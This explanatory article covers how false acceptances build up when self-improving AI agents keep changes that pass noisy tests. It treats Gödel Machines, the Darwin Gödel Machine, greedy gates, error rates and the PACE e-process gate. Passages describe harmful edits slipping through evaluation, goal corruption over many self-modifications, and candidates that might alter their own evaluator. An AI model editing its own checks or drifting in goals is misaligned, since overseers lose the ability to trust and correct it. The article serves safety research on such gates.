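# How false acceptances accumulate over long chains of self-modification

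## What is a false acceptance in a chain of self-modifications?

A self-improving agent is a computer program that alters its own code, instructions or training and keeps the alterations that seem to help. Most current examples consist of a large language model and the software around it, which includes the model's standing instructions, the tools it can call and the order in which it does the steps of a job. The agent proposes a change, runs the changed version on test tasks and compares the results with those of the version in use. If the changed version passes, it replaces the version in use, and the next proposal starts from it. Many rounds of this produce a chain of versions, each built on all the changes accepted before it.

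A false acceptance occurs when a change passes its tests although it does nothing or does harm. This can happen because the tests cover a limited number of tasks. A small chance of such a mistake may be tolerable when a person approves one software update, but an agent that goes through thousands of changes takes that chance thousands of times. The mistakes may add up and limit how long a trustworthy chain can be. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September 2026 that, by the AI company Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

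### The loop, step by step

The incumbent is the version now in use. A candidate is a proposed replacement, and the gate is the rule that accepts or rejects the candidate based on the evidence.

1. A proposer, usually a language model, writes a candidate by editing the incumbent.
2. Both versions attempt a sample of tasks, and a scoring rule marks the attempts.
3. The gate compares the marks. A candidate that passes becomes the incumbent; otherwise the old incumbent stays.
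4. The proposer writes the next candidate by editing whichever version survived.

In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a paper on the acceptance step, the modifiable part is a single block of instructions to a small language model. Each round adds, rewrites, deletes or merges one instruction, and the test is the same 40 problems every time.

The 2026 revision of *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) documents two full rounds of modification. The system modified was an image classifier rather than an agent that edits its own code, but the loop is the same. The starting classifier was right on 65.36 per cent of held-out images. Wu and colleagues trained three copies of it further at different learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) and picked the copy that did best on a development set. Before adopting it, they compared it with the starting classifier on 25,000 random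 draws from a separate pool of images. Only the candidate was right in 3,941 draws and only the starting classifier in 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. They then branched three new copies from the accepted version. The best of these led by 0.43 percentage points on the development set, but on 25,000 new draws only the candidate was right in 401 and only the accepted version in 405, so the gate rejected it.

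In a final audit on 12,804 other images, the accepted version scored 77.35 per cent, and the rejected version classified five more images correctly. That difference is too small to show whether the gate wrongly rejected a slight improvement or correctly rejected a change that had no effect.

### Proof and measurement as grounds for acceptance

The idea of a program that rewrites itself under a strict acceptance rule is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design that accepts a rewrite only with a mathematical proof. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources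 that computing uses. The searcher runs one proof-generating program after another until it proves a "target theorem", which states that switching to a particular new program gives higher utility than continuing with the present one. The machine switches only after finding such a proof, and the new program may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Carrying on includes continuing the search, so the theorem compares the rewrite with all the rewrites that the searcher might still have found. From this Schmidhuber derives that every accepted change is globally optimal, given the utility function and a consistent set of axioms. The comparison also includes the effect of the change on all later changes. The method can in principle handle uncertainty, since the axioms can contain probability theory and the theorem can concern expected utility. Under these assumptions a false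 acceptance cannot happen, so any error would have to come from an axiom that misdescribes the machine, its surroundings or its goal.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limited time and memory prevent the machine from finishing some proofs that do exist. For software built around a trained neural network, this rules out almost every improvement of interest. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool should help, but one that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and no one can prove beforehand which will happen.

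The Darwin Gödel Machine uses measured scores instead of proof. A coding agent built on a fixed language model edits its own Python code, and the new version is tested on a benchmark, a standard set of automatically marked programming tasks. Full runs are expensive and scores are noisy, so testing on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python projects, is done in stages. Each new version first gets ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets fifty more. It goes on to 200 tasks only if it solves over 40 per cent of those sixty and ranks in the top two so far. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the original.

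This system archives every version that still runs and can still edit code, whether or not it is better, instead of using a single gate like the one in step 3 above. It uses the scores to choose which archived version to modify next, favoring high scorers with few offspring but leaving every version some chance. A lucky score therefore does not permanently displace a better version, but it gives a mediocre version more descendants and can make the wrong agent look like the best one at the end.

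Proof and measurement also differ in what they compare. Schmidhuber's utility covers the whole future, including later self-modifications, while a benchmark score covers only present performance on present tasks. Zhang and colleagues connect the two with an explicit assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to come closer to the original ideal by judging a version on its clade, the line of descendants it gives rise to.

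### Why a score can mislead

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent are equally good, each with an even chance of solving any given task in a 40-task test. They will tie in about 9 per cent of such tests. The candidate will score higher in about 46 per cent, and in about 22 per cent it will lead by four tasks or more, an apparent gain of at least ten percentage points. A gate that accepts any higher score would therefore adopt nearly half of all candidates that perform no differently from the incumbent. It would also adopt many that are worse. A candidate with a true success rate of 45 per cent, against the incumbent's 50, would still score higher about 29 per cent of the time.

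More tasks help, though slowly. The noise shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many.

The same effect appears in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The search used at most 50 tasks, and the best agent scored 38.0 per cent on them but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent had scored 14.0 per cent on the 50 tasks and 14.2 per cent on the full benchmark, so most of the gain carried over, but not all of it. An agent picked for a high score on a few tasks will usually do worse on a larger set, because picking high scores favours luck as well as ability. Edits that happened to suit those 50 tasks could also have caused the drop, and these four figures are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

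### Level, power and the two error rates

To say that a candidate is "truly" better one needs a quantity that the sample only estimates. Wu and colleagues define it as U(s), the average score that version s would get over the whole distribution from which the tasks come. The true effect of a change is then

μ = U(candidate) − U(incumbent).

An acceptance is false if μ is zero or negative, and harmful if μ is negative. Wu and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false commitment", and ZayxShawn calls it a "false commit". ZayxShawn's definition has the same form, but it uses the change in accuracy measured by an audit on 120 fresh problems, so the label "false" is an estimate.

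Zero-effect changes count as errors because the gate accepted them on the basis of noise, even though they don't lower the score. The difference between zero-effect and harmful acceptances matters when reading reported error rates. Wu and colleagues compared two gates on artificial chains with known effects, and at least 98.7 per cent of the difference in error between the gates came from chains whose only errors were zero-effect acceptances. But in a numerical task where a quick screening score alone decided which changes to accept, every chain with a false acceptance contained a harmful one.

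The level of a test, written alpha, is the highest probability that it accepts a candidate that is no better. Its power is the probability that it accepts a candidate that is truly better, which depends on how much better the candidate is. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard method, which is to fix the level first and then look for the test that misses the fewest real effects. On the 40 tasks above, "accept any higher score" has a level of about 46 per cent. To bring the level below 5 per cent, the gate must require a lead of at least eight tasks. This reduces its power against a candidate that truly solves 60 per cent of tasks instead of 50 from about 79 per cent to about 21 per cent.

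The statistical term "reject" can be confusing here, because rejecting the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better means accepting the candidate at the gate. A false acceptance is what statisticians call a "false discovery".

Two measures are common for a whole chain. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance anywhere in the chain. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) applies it to an entire sequence of tests with no fixed end. The false discovery rate, from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), is the expected share of acceptances that are false, with the share counted as zero when the gate accepts nothing.

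Consider an invented run. An agent tests 50 candidates, of which 40 are no better than the incumbent and 10 are truly better. Each of the 40 has a 5 per cent chance of passing and each of the 10 an 80 per cent chance. On average 2 useless or harmful candidates and 8 good ones get through. Suppose that exactly this happens, with the following true effects in percentage points:

| Acceptance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
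|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +2 | +1 | 0 | +3 | +1 | −4 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The third acceptance is false and the sixth is harmful, so 2 acceptances in 10 are false. That share describes only this run, and nobody operating the agent would know it. The two error rates describe all the runs that the same set-up might have produced. If the tests are independent, the familywise error rate is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. The false discovery rate is about 19 per cent rather than exactly 20 because it is the average of a ratio, which differs from the ratio of the averages. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) treats the ratio of the averages as a separate measure. Both error rates also differ from the test's level of 5 per cent, which applies only to candidates that are no better. The share of acceptances that are false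 also depends on the test's power and on how many good candidates the proposer supplies.

Benjamini and Hochberg show that the false discovery rate never exceeds the familywise rate, and that the two are equal when no candidate is truly better. This happens when an agent has run out of real improvements but keeps testing. Every acceptance is then false, so after even one, the share of acceptances that are false is 100 per cent.

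They hold that the familywise rate should be controlled when one wrong inference is likely to spoil the overall conclusion. When the conclusion can survive a few errors, as when a medical treatment looks better than the standard one on many separate outcomes, limiting the share of errors is enough and leaves more statistical power. A chain of self-modifications fits neither case exactly. Later versions build on earlier mistakes, which is a reason to control the familywise rate, but mistakenly accepting a modification with zero effect does not change the score.

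### Three questions about a finished chain

For any chain, we can ask whether every accepted change was an improvement, whether most were, and whether the final version is better than the first. In the invented run, most of the accepted changes were improvements, but not all. The true effects add up along the chain as long as the tasks and the scoring stay the same, so the final version is 9 points better than the original.

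Only a yes to "was every change an improvement?" answers the other two questions. Wu and colleagues state as a corollary that if the chance of any false acceptance is at most delta, then with probability at least 1 − delta the incumbent's score never falls. The share of good changes doesn't determine whether a run ends higher than it began because, like the chance of any false acceptance, it doesn't account for the size of a mistake. If the sixth change in the table had lowered the score by 15 points instead of 4, eight of the ten changes would still have been improvements, but the run would have ended 2 points below where it began. In a run with seven changes that had no effect and three that each added 3 points, 70 per cent of the acceptances would be false, but the score would finish 9 points up.

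The Darwin Gödel Machine's published improvement, from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, compares the first version with the best one found. It does not show whether each version in between improved on its parent. Zhang and colleagues report that two versions in the best agent's line of descent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A gate that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both.

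## How fast do small error rates add up over thousands of changes?

If 40 candidates are no better than the incumbent and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass about 87 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for any level and any number of tests. Call a candidate useless if it is truly equal to the incumbent or worse, and suppose that the gate accepts each useless candidate with probability α. It then rejects any one of them with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not alter the chances in any other, these probabilities multiply, and the gate rejects all of T useless candidates with probability (1 − α)ᵀ. The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore

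1 − (1 − α)ᵀ.

For small α this is close to 1 − e^(−αT), so the risk depends almost entirely on the product of α and T. A gate ten times as strict can run ten times as many tests at the same risk. An error becomes more likely than not after about 0.69/α tests, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is 14 tests when α is 0.05, 693 when it is 0.001 and 69,315 when it is 0.00001.

| Level α | Tests T | Chance of at least one false acceptance, if independent | T × α |
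|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.994 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | over 0.9999 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | over 0.9999 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | over 0.9999 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 0.0009995 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.1 |

The usual scientific significance level of 0.05 is far too high to avoid every error over thousands of changes. Even at a level of one in 100,000, a chain that tests 10,000 useless candidates has almost a one in ten chance of accepting at least one.

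### A bound that does not need independence

Independence is a strong assumption when each candidate is an edited copy of whatever survived the earlier tests. The last column of the table uses the union bound, which doesn't require independence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts a run with several false acceptances once for each of them. For T tests at level α, the chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore at most Tα.

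The same product, Tα, is also the average number of false acceptances, since averages add whether or not the events are related. Once Tα exceeds 1, it no longer limits the probability of at least one false acceptance, but it still gives the average number. A gate that tests 10,000 useless candidates at a level of 0.001 will accept ten of them on average.

Wu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for adaptive agents. The agent may choose each candidate and the level of its test based on everything that has happened so far, provided it fixes both before it sees the new evidence. Suppose that a useless candidate's chance of passing never exceeds the level of its test, whatever the earlier results, and that the levels can never add up to more than delta. Then the chance of any false acceptance in the whole chain is at most delta.

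The bound also shows how strict each test must be. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, describe the classical Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated risk equally among a known number of tests. To keep the risk of any false acceptance over 10,000 tests below 5 per cent, each test must have a level of 0.000005. Assuming the tests are independent would allow an only slightly higher level, about 0.00000513.

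Actual error rates can be much lower than these figures, because a test's level is only an upper limit on its error rate. Wu and colleagues simulated chains of 40 rounds with every test at a level of 0.05. Only 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of the chains, depending on the setting, contained a false acceptance, compared with the 87 per cent calculated above for 40 useless candidates. Some of the candidates were better, so accepting them was not an error, and the gate tested only those that looked promising in four preliminary observations. The test also checked the evidence only after 32, 128 and 512 observations, which gave a candidate with no effect roughly a 1 per cent chance of passing, rather than the nominal 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues caution that error rates may not be as low in other settings.

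### Which tests count

T is the number of useless candidates tested, including those the gate rejected, so the number of accepted changes can be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose two agents test candidates at a level of 0.001 and each accepts 20, the first after testing 25 and the second after testing 2,000. By the union bound, the first agent's chance of any false acceptance is at most 2.5 per cent. The second agent's chance is about 86 per cent if nearly all of its candidates are useless.

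Nobody knows which candidates are useless, so a cautious operator counts every test. Wu and colleagues number each test when it opens and keep the number even if the test fails or is cut short. They warn that restarting the program must not quietly reset the count. Testing three candidates in one round and keeping any that passes counts as three tests. Picking the best of three on a development set, then testing only that one on fresh data, counts as one test, which is how they handled their image classifier. Retesting a rejected candidate also counts as a new test. A useless candidate tested ten independent times at a level of 0.05 has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once.

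If an agent tests twice as many candidate changes per day at the same significance level, it will falsely accept twice as many on average, even if its proposals are no worse than before.

### What share of the accepted changes is false?

A chain of changes may consist mostly of improvements even if it almost certainly contains at least one error. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are better than the current version and 900 are useless. If the gate has a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05, it accepts on average 80 of the good proposals and 45 of the useless ones. About 36 per cent of the 125 accepted changes are then false acceptances.

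That is seven times the level of the test, because useless candidates outnumber good ones nine to one before the gate sees any of them. If π is the proportion of good candidates (the base rate), the share of acceptances that are false is approximately

(1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π × power].

The table gives this share for several base rates.

| Good candidates | Level 0.05, power 0.8 | Level 0.05, power 0.2 | Level 0.001, power 0.8 | Level 0.001, power 0.2 |
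|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 69% | 1% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 86% | 96% | 11% | 33% |

The number of tests does not appear in the formula. After 10,000 proposals of the same quality, the agent would have about 450 false acceptances instead of 45, but they would still make up about 36 per cent of all acceptances.

The base rate of good candidates is unlikely to stay the same, though. Early in a run there may be many obvious flaws to fix, but later proposals have less left to improve. The remaining improvements may also be smaller, which lowers a test's power for the same number of tasks. Both changes raise the share of acceptances that are false, even if the gate stays the same. At a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, most new acceptances are false once fewer than one candidate in 17 is good. An operator who assumes that the share of false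 acceptances measured in the first hundred rounds will hold for the next thousand could therefore be badly wrong.

Lowering the level helps a great deal as long as the power does not fall. The two columns for a level of 0.001 assume that the power is maintained, which generally requires testing on more tasks.

### When an error becomes certain

If the chain has no planned end and useless candidates keep arriving, a constant level α gives a (1 − α)ᵀ chance of avoiding every false acceptance over T tests. That chance shrinks towards zero as T grows, however small α is. Even at a level of one in a million, at least one false acceptance becomes more likely than not after about 693,000 tests.

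The outcome is different if the level falls fast enough from one test to the next. With independent tests at levels α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, the chance of no false acceptance at all is the infinite product

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

When every level is below 1, this product is greater than zero if the levels have a finite sum, and zero if their sum is infinite. This is because the logarithm of 1 − α is close to −α when α is small, so the logarithm of the product is finite exactly when the sum of the levels is.

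Wu and colleagues use a schedule with a finite sum, in which test k has level δ/[k(k + 1)]. Each level equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so all the later terms cancel and the levels sum to δ. With δ at 0.05, the levels begin 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042, and an endless series of independent tests has a 95.1 per cent chance of containing no false acceptance. Wu and colleagues give such schedules as a counterexample to the claim that a nonzero error rate at each attempt makes eventual failure certain.

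Levels can shrink towards zero too slowly to keep the overall chance of an error small. If test number k has a level of 0.05/k, the sum of the levels grows without limit, though very slowly. The chance of at least one error is about 31 per cent after 1,000 tests, passes 50 per cent at around 560,000 tests and eventually approaches 100 per cent.

By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the error probabilities in an endless series of tests have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many errors occur, whether or not the tests are independent. If the sum is infinite and the tests are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many errors occur. Independent tests with a constant error rate of α therefore produce false acceptances indefinitely, on average one for every 1/α useless candidates. The lemma does not establish that a series can be free of errors. That follows from the infinite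 product for independent tests, and from the union bound for dependent tests if their error probabilities add up to less than 1.

### What dependence between tests changes

If a gate tests 1,000 useless candidates in each run, and each has a 0.001 chance of passing, the gate falsely accepts an average of one per run. The chance of at least one false acceptance in a run depends on how the errors are related. If the tests are independent, the chance is 63.2 per cent. If the candidates are so alike, and the test tasks so similar, that all the candidates pass or fail together, the chance is only 0.1 per cent, but when an error occurs the gate accepts all 1,000. If the errors exclude one another so that every run contains exactly one, the chance is 100 per cent.

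Candidates in a real chain resemble each other and often face the same tasks, so errors seem likely to cluster somewhat. For example, if the tasks happen to favour longer instructions, the tests could wrongly accept a series of edits that lengthen them. Clustering leaves more runs with no errors and makes the bad runs worse, so a few successful runs are weaker evidence of reliability than they would be if the tests were independent.

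The formula 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ is still an upper limit without independence if a useless candidate has at most a chance α of passing, whatever the earlier results were. Wu and colleagues assume this weaker condition in their theorem. Under it, the chain gets through its first test without a false acceptance with probability at least 1 − α. If it does, it gets through the next with probability at least 1 − α, and so on for all T tests. The case with exactly one error per run breaks this condition, because after 999 correct decisions the last one is sure to be wrong.

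Fresh tasks drawn after the agent has chosen a candidate satisfy the condition, but reused tasks whose results influenced that choice generally do not. With such reused tasks, the true chance of a false acceptance may be higher than α. Neither the formula nor the union bound can correct for this, because both are calculated from α.

According to the comparison by Ramdas and colleagues, dividing a fixed total error rate among the tests limits the chance of any false acceptance, however the tests depend on one another. But most of the methods they list for limiting the share of acceptances that are false need either independence or a condition on how each test relates to earlier decisions.

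### The early argument for near-certainty at each step

Some writers on AI risk were concerned with long series of self-modifications well before large language models existed. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, discussed the objection that a powerful AI could escape any constraint by editing its own code. He replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to want to, just as a person who does not want to kill would not knowingly take a pill that made killing enjoyable. His reply does not rule out an AI changing its goals by mistake.

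Yudkowsky took his answer to this problem from chip design. Manufacturers cannot patch a chip after making it, so engineers prove the design correct in advance, even for chips with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a program generates the formal proof, and a simple verifier checks each step. Yudkowsky wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is just as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI that could invent large designs and verify them this way might keep its goals through many self-modifications.

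The reason to expect a large number of changes is the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this idea to I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find still more improvements to make.

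Yudkowsky's passage on self-modification gives no probability of failure per step, but a simple model shows how reliable each check would have to be. Suppose every modification has the same independent chance p of corrupting the agent's goals, and no later modification repairs the damage. The goals then survive T modifications with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion modifications, p can be no more than about one in 100 billion. Informal reasoning is nowhere near that reliable, and Yudkowsky notes that mathematicians occasionally find a flaw in an informal proof they had accepted. An agent without formal proof would need another very reliable check or would have to make far fewer changes. For 1,000 modifications, a p of about one in 100,000 would give the same 99 per cent chance.

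Statistical tests can reach very strict significance levels with a moderate number of tasks when improvements are large. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 1,800 tasks are enough to detect a true gain of ten percentage points with a power of 0.8 at a level of 0.05, and about 7,900 are enough at a level of one in 100 billion. Detecting a gain of one point takes a hundred times as many tasks at either level. But the significance level covers only errors about the measured score that come from the random choice of tasks. A change could pass by truly improving the score and still alter the agent's goals.

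The assumption that p stays constant is doubtful, because p could fall or rise. If the chance of failure began at 0.1 per cent and each step's chance were 1 per cent smaller than the last, the chances would add up to only 10 per cent over an endless series. An agent might achieve something like this if it checked its changes better as it became more capable. But a bad change to the gate could make every later mistake more likely. Wu and colleagues' guarantee excludes this by assuming that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of how much error probability the chain has used.

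The steps are also not independent, because some faults are common to all of them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the scoring rule, the axioms or the verifier contains a flaw that will eventually let a ruinous change through. This adds at most one percentage point to the total risk, however long the chain is, so counting it again at each step would greatly exaggerate the danger. But making each step stricter does not remove it. Over a billion modifications, cutting p from one in 100 billion to one in a trillion would reduce the total risk from about 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and no further cut could bring it below 1 per cent. Formal proof has the same limitation, since even a flawless proof of ten billion steps depends on its axioms and on the program that checked it. Beyond a certain point, an operator gains more from looking for flaws in the checking system than from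 demanding stronger evidence for each change.

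## What happens when an agent keeps every change that scores higher?

Many self-improving agents use greedy acceptance, the simplest possible gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on a test than the incumbent. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes it in Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" loop, where a language model changes a training program's settings, the program trains for 300 seconds, and the loop keeps the change if the validation error is lower than the best so far. SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's written work instructions, similarly keeps an edit if the agent solves even one more validation task (Wang, Xia and colleagues, *SAGE*, 2026).

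The noise in the benchmark, not the designer, determines the level of a greedy gate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this noise with 60,000 attempts at the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When scores were based on one attempt per task, the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt was counted. A greedy gate would treat many of these differences as improvements.

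In the earlier example of a 40-task test, a candidate with no effect passed a greedy gate about 46 per cent of the time. This rate depends on how many tasks give the two versions different results. It is 31 per cent with 4 such tasks, 41 per cent with 20, and 46 per cent with 100. A change with no effect is therefore slightly more likely to pass on a larger benchmark, because ties are rarer.

A larger benchmark does let fewer harmful changes pass. A candidate whose true loss equals one standard error of the measured difference passes about 16 per cent of the time, but would pass about 2 per cent of the time with four times as many tasks. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that when a candidate with a true loss of one standard error passes, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so it looks like a gain of about half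 a standard error.

Testing several candidates at once makes false acceptance more likely. Suppose an agent writes four candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, and noise affects all five scores equally and independently. Ignoring ties, each version has a one in five chance of scoring highest, so an agent that always keeps the top scorer would replace the incumbent 80 per cent of the time.

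Proposed changes that don't help seem to be common. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and measured each rewrite on 600 separate tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction then in use. *Regimes* (2026) reports a run that started with a score of 0.88 and accepted five changes in a row. Some of the middle changes were real improvements, but the last two were no better than chance, and the final version scored only 0.01 higher than the first.

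### Simple protections against noise

Some systems require more than a higher score. *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates the effect of testing a change on two tasks and requiring both results to improve. Suppose that noise alone makes each result better with probability p and worse with probability p. A change with no effect then passes a greedy gate, which accepts any higher score, with probability 2p − 3p², but it passes the stricter rule with probability only p². For p = 0.2, the greedy gate accepts such a change 28 per cent of the time and the stricter rule 4 per cent.

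*AutoScientists* (2026) compares each gain with the standard deviation of scores between runs of the same program. It accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations at once. For a smaller gain, it runs the candidate again and accepts only if both runs beat the incumbent's score. If the incumbent's score comes from one ordinary run and the noise follows a normal distribution, a change with no effect still passes about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under greedy acceptance. In practice, the incumbent was often accepted because of a lucky score, which is harder to beat.

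### How PACE tests a candidate

PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, replaces the comparison of scores with a statistical test whose level the operator chooses. ZayxShawn published it in June 2026. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and handles one task at a time:

1. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, the wealth stays the same.
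3. If only the candidate succeeds, the gate multiplies the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, it multiplies the wealth by 0.5.
4. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

Giving both versions the same tasks removes the risk that one gets an easier set. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing them reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail can be ignored, because the true effect μ is the probability that only the candidate solves a task minus the probability that only the incumbent does. On average, a useless candidate therefore wins at most half of the tasks that only one version solves.

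A candidate with no losses needs eight wins to be accepted, since 1.5⁷ is about 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with two losses it needs eleven.

The exact McNemar test, a standard paired test, also counts wins and losses, but it is applied only once, after a fixed number of tasks. At a level of 0.05, it would accept a candidate with five wins and no losses. A useless candidate has at most a 1 in 32 chance of getting that record in five disagreements. PACE requires stronger evidence because it checks after every task, and each check gives a useless candidate another chance to pass by luck.

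### Why the error rate is at most 5 per cent

The running wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence that remains valid no matter when one stops looking. Ville's inequality bounds its error, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces that inequality to a theorem about gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with one unit and plays fair games has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

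The proof for PACE takes four steps:

1. For a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, each disagreement multiplies the wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1. For a worse candidate it is below 1. The average wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1.
2. Stopping when the wealth reaches 20 does not change this. The wealth simply stays where it is from then on, as if the multiplier were always 1.
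3. Let p be the probability that the wealth reaches 20 within some number of tasks. The wealth is never negative, so the average at the end is at least 20p. Since this average is at most 1, p is at most 1/20.
4. The same limit applies for any number of tasks, so it also applies if testing could continue forever.

A threshold of 1/α gives a level of α in the same way. Markov's inequality supplies step 3 for a single moment. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls Ville's inequality a "time-uniform generalization" of it. The proof assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning the next disagreement, whatever happened on the earlier tasks. As with the earlier bounds, reused tasks may break this assumption.

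The actual error rate is often far below 5 per cent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why the threshold is too strict when testing has a fixed end. In PACE, for example, the wealth usually jumps past 20 rather than landing on it, and many tests end before a lucky streak can develop. A candidate with no effect that disagrees with the incumbent on 20 tasks has a 2.1 per cent chance of passing. With only 8 to 10 disagreements, the chance is 0.4 per cent, because the candidate must win the first eight to pass.

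This strictness makes small improvements hard to accept. Suppose a candidate alone solves 11 per cent of tasks and the incumbent alone solves 9 per cent, a true gain of two points. The candidate wins 55 per cent of disagreements, but a loss removes more wealth than a win restores, so the wealth tends to shrink. For this candidate, the wealth raised to the power 0.62 has an average that stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 16 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however many tasks are used. Betting a tenth of the wealth instead of half would avoid this limit, but reaching 20 would typically take about 3,000 tasks.

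### The experiments with a planted improvement

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, mainly using grade-school mathematics problems. A separate language model proposed the edits to the agent's instructions. The gate reused the same 40 problems, and an audit on 120 others labelled the acceptances.

In one set of experiments, the agent began with an instruction that greatly harmed its performance, so removing it was a known real improvement among many edits of doubtful value. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds. It leaves out the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which could not solve the problems even without the instruction.

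| Model | Gate | Acceptances per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | +57 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +57 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | +54 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +74 |

In every run, PACE accepted only the planted improvement. This made no difference to final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE's final accuracy was on average 20 points higher than that of the greedy runs, but the greedy runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 30 points) that five runs are too few to establish the size of the advantage. PACE also used about 18 per cent fewer test problems because it could stop early.

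A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well, so these runs support paired testing but not e-processes in particular. The planted improvement was also very easy to detect. When ZayxShawn used a milder bad instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. Greedy acceptance was therefore better for the final score in that experiment, even though 17 per cent of the changes it accepted were harmful.

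### The experiments without a real improvement

Another set of experiments had no planted improvement, and the agents' answers varied randomly between attempts. Here ZayxShawn made three runs per model.

| Model | Gate | Acceptances per run | False | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| 0.5 billion | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
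| 1.5 billion | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

The greedy agents kept changing their instructions without getting better. PACE accepted almost no changes. It averaged 0.3 acceptances over three runs, which means one acceptance in total. Its false share of 33 per cent suggests that this acceptance was false and that the two runs without any were counted as zero. The pattern was the same on another set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, where greedy gates accepted 12 to 16 edits per run and PACE accepted none.

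The difference in the number of acceptances is large enough to be convincing, but the exact share of acceptances that were false is less certain. If an edit changes whether the agent is right on one problem in ten, an audit on 120 problems has a standard error of about three points, so it could easily label a true gain of one point as false. The audit also ran the agents without random variation, so an edit that helped only under random variation would have counted as false.

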